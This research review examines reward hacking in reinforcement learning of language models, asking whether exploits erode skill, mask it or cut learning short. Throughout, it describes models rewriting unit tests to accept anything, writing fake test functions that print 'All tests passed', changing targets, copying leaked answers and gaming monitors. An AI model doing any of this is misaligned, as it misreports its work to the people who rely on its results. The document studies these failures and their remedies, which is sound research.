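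In the paper's sample responses, the models use exploits instead of continuing to work on the problem, which is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tries three combinations, gets 29, 163 and 175, and changes the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reports that a search of simple combinations has failed, leaves the expression empty and rewrites the test to accept anything. The problem has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. The responses show that the exploits let the models stop looking for it, but not whether either model could have found it with more effort.

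The cases in which true reward levelled off are a little easier to interpret. If it levelled off above its starting point, the skill can't have eroded, because the model was still solving more problems than before. The model may have learned less than it would have without the loophole, but confirming that would require a control model trained without the loophole and a test with the loophole closed. The researchers also looked for hacking on HumanEval and LeetCode problems, but reported the share of passing solutions that were hacks, not how many problems the models could solve.

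*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an important earlier example of such curves. It studied policies optimised too hard against a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences, and found that true reward fell while the proxy reward rose. It too measured the reward that a policy's outputs earn, not the policy's skill.

### Leaked answers and lucky guesses

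*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* studies models that found the answer in the prompt, rather than tampering with a test or padding their answers as in the runs described so far. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, with each correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and on programming problems with a similar leak. They trained a control model on the same kinds of problems without the leak.

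A response counted as truly correct only if it was right with a correct hint and stayed right when the hint was replaced with a wrong one. The "early checkpoint" is the model after 10 training steps on mathematics or 20 on programming, before hacking had taken over.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, leaked answers | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fully trained, leaked answers | 5.7% | 16.2% |
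| Clean-trained control | 48.4% | 36.5% |

The paper treats the gap between the last two rows, 42.7 points on mathematics, as the damage done by reward hacking. But the test keeps the hints and makes them wrong, so a model that has learned to trust them will copy the wrong answer and fail, even on a problem it could have solved without a hint. A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model can't do the mathematics or just that it trusted the hint.

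The speed of the change also suggests masking. By step 20, the hacking rate on the mathematics problems had reached 92%. Ten updates seem enough for a model to start relying on a hint it can already read, but very few for it to lose most of its mathematical skill. The paper gives one example of the right test, in which the model answers 6, the correct answer, with the hint and 5 without it. The same comparison on all 440 test problems would show how much skill was left.

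The programming results look more like forgone learning. The hacked model finished only 3.4 points below its early checkpoint, or about nine of the 271 test problems, while the control finished about 17 points above that checkpoint. Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern on LeetCode, where hacked models stayed near their starting level and the control improved. But the wrong hints make the hacked model's score hard to interpret, so masking could account for some of the gap.

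The paper's other task, which has no leak, trains Qwen3-4B on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Because each question has only a few options, a model can earn the reward by guessing or by reaching the right letter through bad reasoning. By step 30, a GPT-5 judge classed 78.3% of responses as hacks of this kind. Training accuracy rose sharply, but test accuracy fell from 45.6% at an intermediate checkpoint to 44.3% with further training.

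The researchers present this drop as an illustration of the harm done by reward hacking, but it is only three questions out of 230. It is better evidence that the model had stopped improving. Finetuning the checkpoint on responses selected for sound reasoning raised accuracy to 53.5%, so the model could still improve. But guessing may not be what held it back. It trained on only 1,000 questions, and a model can also raise its training accuracy by memorising answers, which requires no loophole. The usual control, training without the loophole, isn't available here because removing the possibility of guessing from a multiple-choice question changes the task.

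### Sorting the results

None of these experiments clearly shows erosion. The best evidence of any harm to a skill comes from LeetCode, and it suggests forgone learning. The largest falls in performance are the ones that masking could most easily explain.

| Experiment | Main result | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, LeetCode | Mostly hacked runs stayed near the untrained model's 12%; the control finished far higher | Forgone learning, though masking may account for part of it |
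| Wong and colleagues, medical advice | Stopping the hacking did not improve performance | No harm detected |
| Wong and colleagues, biographies | Correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, but supported claims seem to have increased | Undetermined |
| Wu and Tang, LeetCode | 1.2% against 15.2% for Phi, 1.9% against 6.8% for Llama | Probably mostly masking |
| Wu and Tang, HumanEval | Hacked Phi finished 11 points below the control | Undetermined: erosion or forgone learning |
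| *Countdown-Code*, reinforcement learning alone | True reward levelled off in the two models that hacked | Undetermined: forgone learning is possible |
| *Countdown-Code*, after finetuning | True reward fell in two models, with the loophole open | Undetermined: masking not excluded |
| *Gradient Fingerprints*, mathematics | 5.7% against 48.4%, with wrong hints in the test | Undetermined: masking likely |
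| *Gradient Fingerprints*, programming | 16.2% against 36.5%, close to the early checkpoint | Forgone learning or masking |
| *Gradient Fingerprints*, logic questions | Test accuracy stayed at about 45% | Undetermined: no control |

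## Whether hacking causes learning to stall or follows from it

In two of the *Countdown-Code* models, true reward levelled off as hacking began. The exploit may have replaced real solutions and left the model little to learn from, or the model may have already stopped improving at the game and had no other way to earn more reward. The MIT homework records have the same ambiguity.

If hacking causes learning to stall, closing the loophole should restart it. If learning stalls first and hacking follows, closing the loophole would leave the model stalled, and training on problems it can sometimes solve would help more.

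Training curves alone can't show whether hacking causes learning to stall or follows from it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues trained two copies of a model to find rules about toy trains, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". One copy's verifier accepted any answer that labelled the given trains correctly, even a bare list of which trains go east. The other copy's verifier renamed the trains before checking, so a list failed. In the copy whose verifier accepted lists, a gap between the two verifiers' scores opened midway through training and kept widening. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. So the faulty verifier caused the hacking, but the gap doesn't show whether the model's progress on real rules had slowed before the gap opened.

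To tell whether hacking stalls learning or follows from it, researchers have to change one and see whether the other changes. The clean-trained controls, which had no loophole to exploit, test whether hacking holds back learning. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs, models that had been improving before they hacked finished far below the control, so the exploit seems to have cut learning short, at least in those runs.

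Testing the opposite order means changing how much reward the model can earn honestly while leaving the loophole alone.

### Three phases of hacking

Wu and Tang saw hacking start, stop and start again in both of their main models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and in all five repetitions with different random seeds.

For roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests and still failed. In one response at step 5, Phi's task was to check whether two strings are one edit apart. It wrote a test with the wrong answer for "abc" and "abdc", which are one edit apart. The response failed this test and earned only the half point for code that compiles.

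From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success on medium and hard ones. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that only print a message such as "All tests passed". This earned the full 3.5 points and soon became the dominant strategy.

This looks like a stall followed by hacking, which Wu and Tang explain by arguing that honest reward was too scarce to keep the models solving problems. But the honest phase lasted only about 15 steps, or 240 problems at 16 per step, which is too short to show that learning had stopped. The models may still have been improving slowly when they switched to the exploit.

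### Limiting how many correct solutions count

Wu and Tang tested their explanation by adding easy problems and removing the hard ones. Phi then kept solving problems honestly and never went back to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer problems, still went back to hacking.

Easier problems could also reduce hacking for other reasons, such as needing shorter programs or resembling problems the model had seen before. So Wu and Tang kept the easier set and limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. They tried limits of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 out of the 256 rollouts in each step, or from about 20% down to 4%. In both models, the honest phase was shorter and successful hacking began sooner when the limit was lower.

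This is the strongest evidence that scarce honest reward leads to hacking. Every run used the same problems, starting model and loophole. The researchers set the limit before training began, so hacking can't have caused the scarcity, as it could in an ordinary run where correct solutions become rare while exploits spread.

The limit may work partly by increasing the weight GRPO gives each exploit. In a group of 16 rollouts with 8 solutions, 1 exploit and 7 failures, the exploit gets a weight of $\sqrt{7/9} = 0.88$. If the limit discards 6 of the solutions before GRPO compares the rewards, 3 accepted rollouts remain against 7 failures, and the exploit's weight rises to $\sqrt{7/3} = 1.53$. If the limit discards them afterwards, the weight stays at 0.88, and the only change is that fewer solutions compete with the exploit. This doesn't undermine the result, because hard problems also raise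 an exploit's weight, but the size of the effect may depend on when the limit discards solutions.

More importantly, the limit doesn't separate the effect of scarce honest reward from that of stalled learning, because a model that gets less reward for its solutions also learns less from them. Applying the same limit in an environment with no loophole would show how much it slows learning. Imposing it only after the model had become good at the problems would show whether hacking still starts when the model has the skill but gets little reward for using it.

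### Easier problems for Qwen3-4B

Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty on a larger scale, with ten runs on each of three sets of 992 LeetCode problems. The hard set, which they used in their other coding runs, left out problems that Qwen3-4B always solved. The medium set was a random sample of the original problems, and the easy set was the easiest 992. The model's average solve rate before training was 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. They gave every model the same final test.

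Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. That difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). There is stronger evidence for a difference in timing, as hacking began about 70 steps later on the easy set (p < 0.001). Runs with monitors showed the same trends.

Even among runs that hacked, those on the easy set finished about 4 percentage points higher on the final test with the loophole closed (p = 0.03). Wong and colleagues suggest that easier problems help keep the model's knowledge from degenerating, but there are simpler explanations. A model that starts hacking 70 steps later has had 70 more steps of mostly honest practice, and it may also learn more per step from problems it solves half the time. A clean-trained control on the easy set would help separate these explanations.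 If that control also finished 4 points above the hard-set control, hacking would not explain the difference.

Models in the easy runs might have needed more training to find the exploit, so the researchers extended all ten runs from 400 steps to 800. Neither hacking rates nor test scores changed significantly, and the changes within individual runs were small.

The extension also suggests that stalled learning isn't enough to cause hacking. The runs that hadn't hacked by step 400 made little further progress on the test, but they still didn't hack in the next 400 steps, even though the loophole was open. They had presumably become good at their training problems, and a correct solution earns as much reward as an exploit. Hacking seems to depend on how much reward honest attempts earn, whether or not the model is still improving.

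Wong and colleagues also tried increasing honest reward by giving partial credit for each test passed. Hacking began slightly later, but the difference wasn't significant. The models found the exploit just as soon, but it took longer to spread, probably because partial credit raised the average reward, which reduced the weight on the first exploits. This result weakly supports the same explanation.

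### Difficulty as a common cause

Difficulty might also increase hacking and hold back learning separately, without either causing the other.

Models that are no longer being trained also hack more on harder tasks. Across all the models they tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels of their train puzzles and 458 on the ten hardest. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and found that hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested.

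In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that grows as a model's failures accumulate and rises before the model hacks a hard or impossible coding task. Subtracting a moderate amount of this pattern made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, hack less. In another, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was no stronger when the model hacked than when it failed honestly. In some models, then, doing badly on a task may make hacking more likely even if the model's skill has not changed.

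Hard problems can also damage learning even when nobody has planted a loophole. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on single problems. Easy and medium problems gave fairly stable results, but many hard ones sharply reduced later performance, sometimes below the untrained model's. The paper explains that the rare rewards on a hard problem often go to a lucky answer or faulty reasoning. If that is right, the harm comes from rewarding shortcuts, but a developer looking only for deliberate exploits such as fake tests would miss it.

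When a harder problem set produces both more hacking and less learning, some of the lost learning may come from the difficulty rather than the hacking. Limiting correct rollouts avoids this confound because the difficulty stays the same. Training on the same problems in a different order also avoids it.

### The same problems in a different order

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of them, the loophole was the familiar one of writing a fake run_tests(). They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They count responses that solve the problem but also weaken the tests as hacks, so a run can reach onset while many of its solutions still work.

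SimHack is a simulator built to predict when hacking will begin without doing the full training run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response. It uses a few real runs to estimate how a reward for a response to one problem changes these probabilities on other problems. Once fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset of hacking for eight ways of training the larger model, with an average error of 11.3%.

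Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, and tested them in real runs against four simpler ones: random, easiest first, most often hacked first and most often hacked last. With the chosen orderings, hacking began after almost twice as many steps on average (96.6% later). The rate of correct, hack-free responses was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so a rate of 30%, for example, would rise to about 31.4%.

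That accuracy comes from before onset, as if the developer had stopped training once hacking broke out, so it doesn't show what hacking does to the skill afterwards. The gain is also small for nearly twice as much training before onset. Learning may already have been slowing down by then, or the orderings that delayed hacking may have been worse for learning, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

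Wong and colleagues found that training on an easier set of problems delayed hacking, but starting with the easiest problems brought it on earlier than many other orderings did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an easy-first ordering only postpones the hard problems that an easier set replaces. Deng and colleagues suggest that once the hard problems come together, correct solutions are too rare to compete with exploits.

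Suppose the model solves the problem in 20% of rollouts on average, and each training step has 256 rollouts. If the problems come in random order, each step contains about 51 correct rollouts. If the easiest problems come first, an early step might have a solve rate of 35% and contain about 90 correct rollouts, while a late step at 5% would contain about 13, close to Wu and Tang's tightest limit of 10. The total honest reward may be the same in both orderings, but easy-first training leaves the model short of it for many late steps in a row, long enough for an exploit to take over.

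If this explanation is right, the best ordering would keep some solvable problems in every step. Putting the hardest problems first should also go badly, because the model would run short of solvable problems when it is weakest. The four simpler orderings didn't include hardest-first, so trying it would be a good test of the explanation.

The onset of hacking depends on more than honest reward. Deng and colleagues found that hacking could begin earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. A scarcity of honest reward doesn't explain this, because more attempts should also turn up more correct solutions. But more attempts also make the model more likely to stumble on a rare exploit. An exploit as rare as the LeetCode one was before training would be about four times as likely to appear in a group of 64 attempts as in a group of 16.

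### When the task is too hard or too easy

Learning can stall without hacking when a model solves a problem almost every time or never solves it, because a group of attempts with identical rewards provides no training signal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes this stall on problems a model almost always solves. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) studied 98 mathematics problems that a model never solved. When the prompt included help drawn from the solutions, the model solved 78 of the problems at least once. A model can therefore stall on problems within its reach because it never gets a reward to learn from.

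Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) looks at what happens to an exploit in each case. Prime Intellect, a company that offers reinforcement learning as a service, trained Llama-3.2-1B for 100 steps to write short texts that obey rules such as "use no commas" and "write exactly five sentences". The model also got a hidden reward for including the word "silver", which the prompt never asked for. The total reward was

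$$(1-w)\times\text{visible score} + w\times\text{hidden score},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the hidden word. The company kept the prompts the same and changed how it scored the rules.

| How the rules were scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
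| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the task was too hard for the model, and slowest when the model could steadily improve. In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v". According to the post, the rule encouraged "silver" even though it banned the word, because the rule was so hard to follow that the visible score stopped rising.

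These runs were small and cheap, and they come from a company blog post that also advertises free credits for its training service. The post gives one figure per setting with no measure of random variation, so the difference between 51 and 58 steps may be due to chance. The last two rows also don't fully fit the explanation, because the visible score improved more in the run where the word spread sooner. The contrast between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing, and it agrees with the larger studies.

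The result for easy tasks may not carry over to LeetCode. A response that already obeys every rule can still earn more reward by adding "silver", so when all the visible scores are equal, only that word can make a difference to the reward. A correct LeetCode solution already earns the maximum, so adding a fake test gains nothing. This would explain why having nothing left to learn encouraged hacking in the "silver" task, while Wong and colleagues' honest runs on easy problems stayed honest for another 400 steps.

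### Does hacking feed on itself?

On LeetCode, hacking and stalled learning appear to cause each other. Models learn more when researchers remove the loophole, and they hack sooner when researchers make honest reward scarce. Together, these results suggest a self-reinforcing loop, though only one of the two possible loops involves the skill.

In the simpler loop, exploits replace honest attempts, so fewer responses are correct. Suppose the success rate of honest attempts stays at 20%. A step of 256 rollouts then contains about 51 correct solutions when there are no exploits, about 20 when exploits make up 60% of rollouts, and about 10 when they make up 80%. The last two figures match the two lowest limits in Wu and Tang's experiment, where lower limits brought on hacking faster. As exploits spread, they therefore create a shortage of correct solutions that helps them spread further, even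 if the model's programming ability has not declined.

The evidence for this loop is good but indirect. Wu and Tang imposed their limits from outside, and nobody has tested whether preventing the shortage partway through a takeover slows hacking. Moya and colleagues' equations contain a similar feedback, but it holds only at the model's current state and doesn't guarantee continued growth.

In the other loop, hacking would hold back the skill, and the weaker skill would then lead to more hacking. No experiment has shown this, and it is unlikely to explain the takeover itself, which is often very fast. In Prime Intellect's runs, the planted word went from almost never appearing to appearing in half of responses in about 20 steps. Little skill can be gained or lost in that time. The 800-step extension also counts somewhat against it. If hacking kept weakening the skill and the weaker skill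 kept increasing hacking, the runs that had hacked by step 400 should have got worse by step 800, and they didn't. (Once nearly every rollout exploits the loophole, though, there is little reward signal left to change anything.)

Lost skill might matter more over several rounds of training. A model that hacked one set of problems would start the next with less skill than a model trained without hacking, earn less reward from legitimate solutions and perhaps turn to a new loophole sooner. To test this, researchers could take two models that exploit equally often but differ in skill, give both a new loophole and compare how soon each starts to exploit it.

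Deng and colleagues' data might already contain part of the answer. Their simulator estimates how rewarding a hack on one problem changes the odds of a correct response relative to a failed one on other problems. This is close to $c$ in the mathematical model above, which determines whether practicing hacks harms or helps the skill. They report only how hacks spread to other problems, but they plan to release the data.

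## Training on partly faulty rewards, and repairing them

In the LeetCode runs, the model could exploit the loophole on every problem, and doing so always earned full reward. Many verifiers have milder faults. Unit tests may miss some bugs, and an AI judge may misgrade some answers. How much such faults erode a skill depends less on how many mistakes the verifier makes than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

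### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes fall at random. A correct response then gets 0.8 points on average and a wrong one 0.2. Correct responses still get more reward, but by a smaller margin than with a perfect verifier, so the model should learn the same thing more slowly. In the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, the outcome depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.6. The model can still learn the task completely if the difference is above zero, but training collapses if it is below zero.

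Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupting the test results. In their main experiment, they randomly picked a fraction of the rollout groups and swapped passes and failures for every rollout in them. They measured skill with the real tests on 90 other problems.

The model's average score was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training on clean rewards. With up to 20% of groups inverted, its final score was within 1 percentage point of the clean result, and with 30% inverted it was 2 points below. These estimates are rough (at 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), but any loss is small compared with the 40 points the model gained. The score dropped substantially only when 40% or more of the groups were inverted.

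GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if a fraction $p$ of groups are inverted, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times its normal value. With 30% of groups inverted, it is still 40% of normal, and at 50% it is zero. Mistakes about single rollouts or single tests seemed to do more harm. At a noise rate of 10%, the best scores in those runs averaged 0.864 and 0.854, respectively, compared with 0.900 for clean training, though there were only two runs of each kind.

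Researchers disagree about how much random noise a model can tolerate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two papers from 2025. Lv and colleagues found little harm with up to 40% of labels flipped. Cai and colleagues found more, but they could undo it with a correction that amounts to changing the learning rate. If changing the learning rate is enough to undo the harm, the noise slowed learning without doing lasting damage.

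### Errors a model can learn to produce

Egashira and colleagues then studied verifier mistakes that depend on what the model writes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and introduced one fault at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier.

| Planted fault | What happened to true reward |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Rose more slowly, to a similar final level |
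| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Rose, then levelled off below clean training |
| Accepts anything containing the word "Certainly" | Rose, then levelled off below clean training |
| Accepts anything containing the word "python" | Fell to near zero |

Wrongly accepting bad answers was much more harmful than wrongly rejecting correct ones. Wrong rejections did little lasting harm, even when they followed a pattern, because the models learned to avoid the format that triggered them and then kept improving.

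The two trigger words had very different effects. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The exploit cost one word and left the honest attempt in place, so there is little reason to suspect masking, and the true reward in these runs is a fair measure of skill. It levelled off because a model that always writes "Certainly" gets full reward on every rollout, which makes every advantage zero. This is a cleaner case of forgone learning than any of the LeetCode runs. (A model might also take less care over its sums once accuracy stops paying, but the attempt is at least there to judge.)

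A model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like Python code and then made up the output. In one example, it answered about −33 to a sum that comes to 79.637. Egashira and colleagues describe this as unlearning. But they measured true reward on the training rollouts, while the loophole was open, so the collapse in true reward could equally mean that the hack was masking a skill the model still had. Asking the trained model to do the sum without code would be an easy way to find out.

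The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted these outcomes. Few responses from an untrained model set off a rare trigger, so a verifier can look almost perfect at first and still cause a total collapse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The rule in *Rate or Fate?* assumes this share stays fixed.

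A verifier that makes more errors can do less harm. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more mistakes, caused only a plateau. A likely reason is that the safest answer is the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer only when the verifier accepts near misses on both sides.

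Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI judges, whose mistakes are neither random nor planted. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704. That is still about 0.22 above the untrained model's score, so the skill had not eroded at that point, but the model had improved only about half as much as it did with clean training. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model had learned to exploit the smaller judge or was just held back by its more frequent mistakes.

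### Gains from wrong or random rewards

Plesner and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), which found that Qwen models could get better at mathematics when trained on incorrect rewards. If that is right, a model might keep learning while it hacks, regardless of which answers the verifier accepts.

Later work disputes that the models had learned any mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen problems from the MATH-500 benchmark in its earlier training. The researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On those problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, while random and incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) compared three models on six benchmarks before and after training on incorrect rewards. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, but Llama-3.1-8B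 and OLMo-2-7B stayed at the same low level. The paper concludes that the training brought out answers Qwen had memorised.

Memorised answers may not explain all the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which reviews the dispute, mentions smaller gains on another benchmark, LiveMathBench, that other researchers tentatively attribute to better formatting or dormant ability. On any of these explanations, including memorisation, training on the worthless reward brought out something the model already had rather than teaching it anything new.

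This affects how to read two earlier results. Memorised answers may explain part of Qwen's jump on MATH500 after training on a single mathematics problem, since the same model family and benchmark are under suspicion here. That jump had seemed to point to a skill shared between problems. The second result is the gap between hacked models and their clean-trained controls. Some of a control's gain may be ability that the model already had and training brought out. If so, a hacked model that lags behind may have the same ability and lack only practice in showing it, and a short period of training with correct rewards would close much of the gap.

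### Mixing sound tasks with faulty ones

A training set can also contain a loophole in only some of its tasks. The medical environment comes close to this, because going along with the patient was the right answer half the time, but Wong and colleagues kept that proportion fixed. Researchers could test the effect of the proportion by training the same model on problem sets in which, say, 10%, 30% and 50% of the problems have the loophole.

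The many-problem model gives a rough prediction. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the problems have the loophole and that the model can't tell which. At the start, when all the problems are equally hard, the exploit logit changes at

$$\dot h = P_{hack}\,\big[f\,(1-P_{hack}) - P_{solve}\big].$$

A rare exploit therefore spreads only if $f$ is larger than the solve rate. If the model solves 20% of problems, a loophole in 10% of them should do no harm, but a loophole in 30% should let the exploit spread. Even then, real solutions to the sound problems still earn reward, so the skill keeps improving, and the exploit dies out once the solve rate passes 30%. In this simple model, a modest share of sound problems would protect the skill.

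A real model might well distinguish the faulty problems from the sound ones, for example if only the faulty ones mention run_tests(). It could then exploit the loophole on the faulty problems and solve the sound ones honestly. This would lower the true reward on the faulty problems, but practice on the sound ones would still build any skills the two groups share.

Faulty examples can also enter training before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, finetuning two models on responses that included 1.2% hacks was enough to make them hack later. To measure the effect of the share of hacks, the researchers finetuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 responses, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each.

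| Model | Final hacking rate, 5% hacks | Final hacking rate, 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

Hacking also began later at the 5% dose in all three models. The dose affected only how soon Llama began to hack, but it also affected how much the Qwen models hacked in the end.

The number of hacks in the data seems to matter less than their share. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after finetuning on the larger set, which had about 190 hacks among 15,600 responses. With 100 hacks among 2,000 responses, its hacking rate reached 80%. The paper attributes the difference to concentration, but the larger set also contained about eight times as many correct solutions. Training on more correct solutions can help a model earn more reward without hacking, and on LeetCode,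 earning plenty of reward this way delayed hacking. This experiment measured hacking, not skill, so it can't show how well each model could still play the game.

### Penalties and screening

A developer who can detect exploits can leave the loophole open and change what the model learns from it. *Steering RL Training* compared two ways of doing this on LeetCode. A penalty subtracts 3 points from any response that a monitor flags. Screening drops flagged responses from the update, so the model learns nothing from them.

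With perfect labels, both methods beat the clean-trained control on problems without the loophole. This is odd, at least for the penalty, because an exploit that earns 3.5 points and loses 3 nets 0.5, the same as an honest failure. Training should therefore have gone about as it does with the loophole closed. The post suggests that the control may have picked up an unnoticed habit similar to hacking, or that hacking is associated with poor reasoning in general.

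Chance is another possible explanation. There were three runs of each kind, and the significance test compared average scores problem by problem, which accounts for differences between problems but not for chance variation between runs. The later paper by Wong and colleagues, which used longer runs, is less encouraging. Hacking emerged in four of the ten runs that used screening with perfect labels, and the researchers conclude that no intervention fully stopped hacking without some effect on performance.

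Hacking could break out despite perfect labels because the monitor flagged a response only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Responses that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in training, and their high reward reinforced overwriting. Penalties were less affected by this in the first round of runs because they actively discouraged the flagged responses.

#### Mistaken labels

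Real monitors make mistakes, and these affect both hacking and skill. Take a monitor that is wrong at random a fraction $e$ of the time, and a model whose honest attempts succeed at a rate $s$. If all the code compiles and the penalty is 3 points, the average rewards are

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 3e, \qquad \text{exploit: } 0.5 + 3e.$$

Honest attempts earn more reward on average than exploits only when $s > 2e$, where $s$ is the model's solve rate and $e$ is the monitor's error rate. The model therefore has to solve more than 20% of the problems if the monitor is 90% accurate, and more than 60% if it is 70% accurate. For a 90% accurate monitor and a 35% solve rate, Wong and colleagues give average rewards of about 1.25 points for an honest attempt and 0.8 for an exploit. The less often a model can solve a problem, the more accurate the monitor has to be.

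These are averages, and individual runs can differ from them. In the first round of experiments, a monitor's accuracy was not significantly related to whether hacking took over. An AI judge that was right only about half the time still gave some protection when its flags led to a penalty, probably because it caught 85 to 95% of the hacks and made most of its mistakes on other responses.

Those other mistakes reduce the model's skill. Across the runs, a monitor's accuracy was strongly correlated with the model's final performance (0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties). When a monitor wrongly penalises a correct solution, the solution receives 0.5 points, no more than a failure, and GRPO applies the penalty to every line of it. Screening discards the solution without penalising it, though this still wastes a useful example. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage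 points higher than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

However, hacking rose above 20% in four of the screened runs but only one of the penalised ones. According to the post's calculation, a bigger penalty would have prevented the rise in that one run. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 4 points, an exploit earns −0.10 on average, which is less than the 0.5 for an honest failure. But with that penalty, a correct solution that the monitor flags by mistake earns −0.5, and the model learns to avoid such solutions.

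As with verifiers, a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training, because it also matters whether its errors are random or learnable. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random. These stopped hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because a model can learn to write responses that a real monitor misjudges.

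#### Partial penalties and warnings

In *Countdown-Code*, the researchers could detect every hack by checking whether the model had edited the files. They reduced the reward for a hack from the full 1 by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had hacked the most, and its true reward recovered and kept improving.

The hack didn't remain common, even though it earned 0.75 and a failure earned nothing. In a group of eight with four correct solutions and four hacks, the average reward is 0.875, so the hacks score below average and become less likely. The penalty therefore favors solving the problem whenever the model can. The medical environment also favored solving over hacking, and hacking did no detectable harm to the skill there.

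The researchers also tried telling the model not to modify the tests. This stopped most of the hacking, but true reward settled at around 40% with a mild warning and fell to zero with a stern one. The model that got the stern warning neither hacked nor solved the problems. A fall in hacking therefore doesn't prove that the skill has come back, and anyone repairing a training run needs to measure both hacking and skill.

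### Auditing some of the responses

Checking every response correctly is often too expensive, so Moya and colleagues asked how much they could achieve by checking only a sample. They first proved that some checking is unavoidable. No one can tell from the ordinary training record (the prompts, responses, rewards and weights) whether a run is full of hacks or every accepted response is right. So no method that uses only this record can guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses.

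The correction uses audits to determine whether accepted responses are really correct. The method uses the audited hacks to compute a change to the model's parameters that would make them less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would affect how fast reward grows. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, a change that keeps their total probability the same must shift probability from hacks to correct responses.

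On the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO reduced correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. Auditing every accepted response instead raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. These are averages over five runs of Qwen2-0.5B. The audits in these runs were always right, though, and according to the paper, inaccurate audits would weaken the correction.

The corrected models solved the problems even though the misleading hint in the test prompts still showed them an exploit. This shows that the model could reach almost perfect accuracy within 20 rounds of training, but the correction was in place from the first round, so it prevented hacking rather than reversing it. To test whether the uncorrected model had kept its ability to replace digits, the researchers would have to turn on the correction after correctness had fallen to 2.2% and measure how long recovery took.

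### Asking for the exploit during training

With inoculation prompting, the developer instead uses the training prompt to ask the model to use the exploit, or to tell it that the exploit is acceptable, and removes this text after training. The idea is that a model that hacks because of the text has less reason to hack once it is gone.

Inoculation should help with masking but not with forgone learning. If it works, it stops the hacking habit from carrying over, so the model can use whatever skill it has. But the model still spends its training on exploits, so it gets as little practice at the real task as in any other hacked run.

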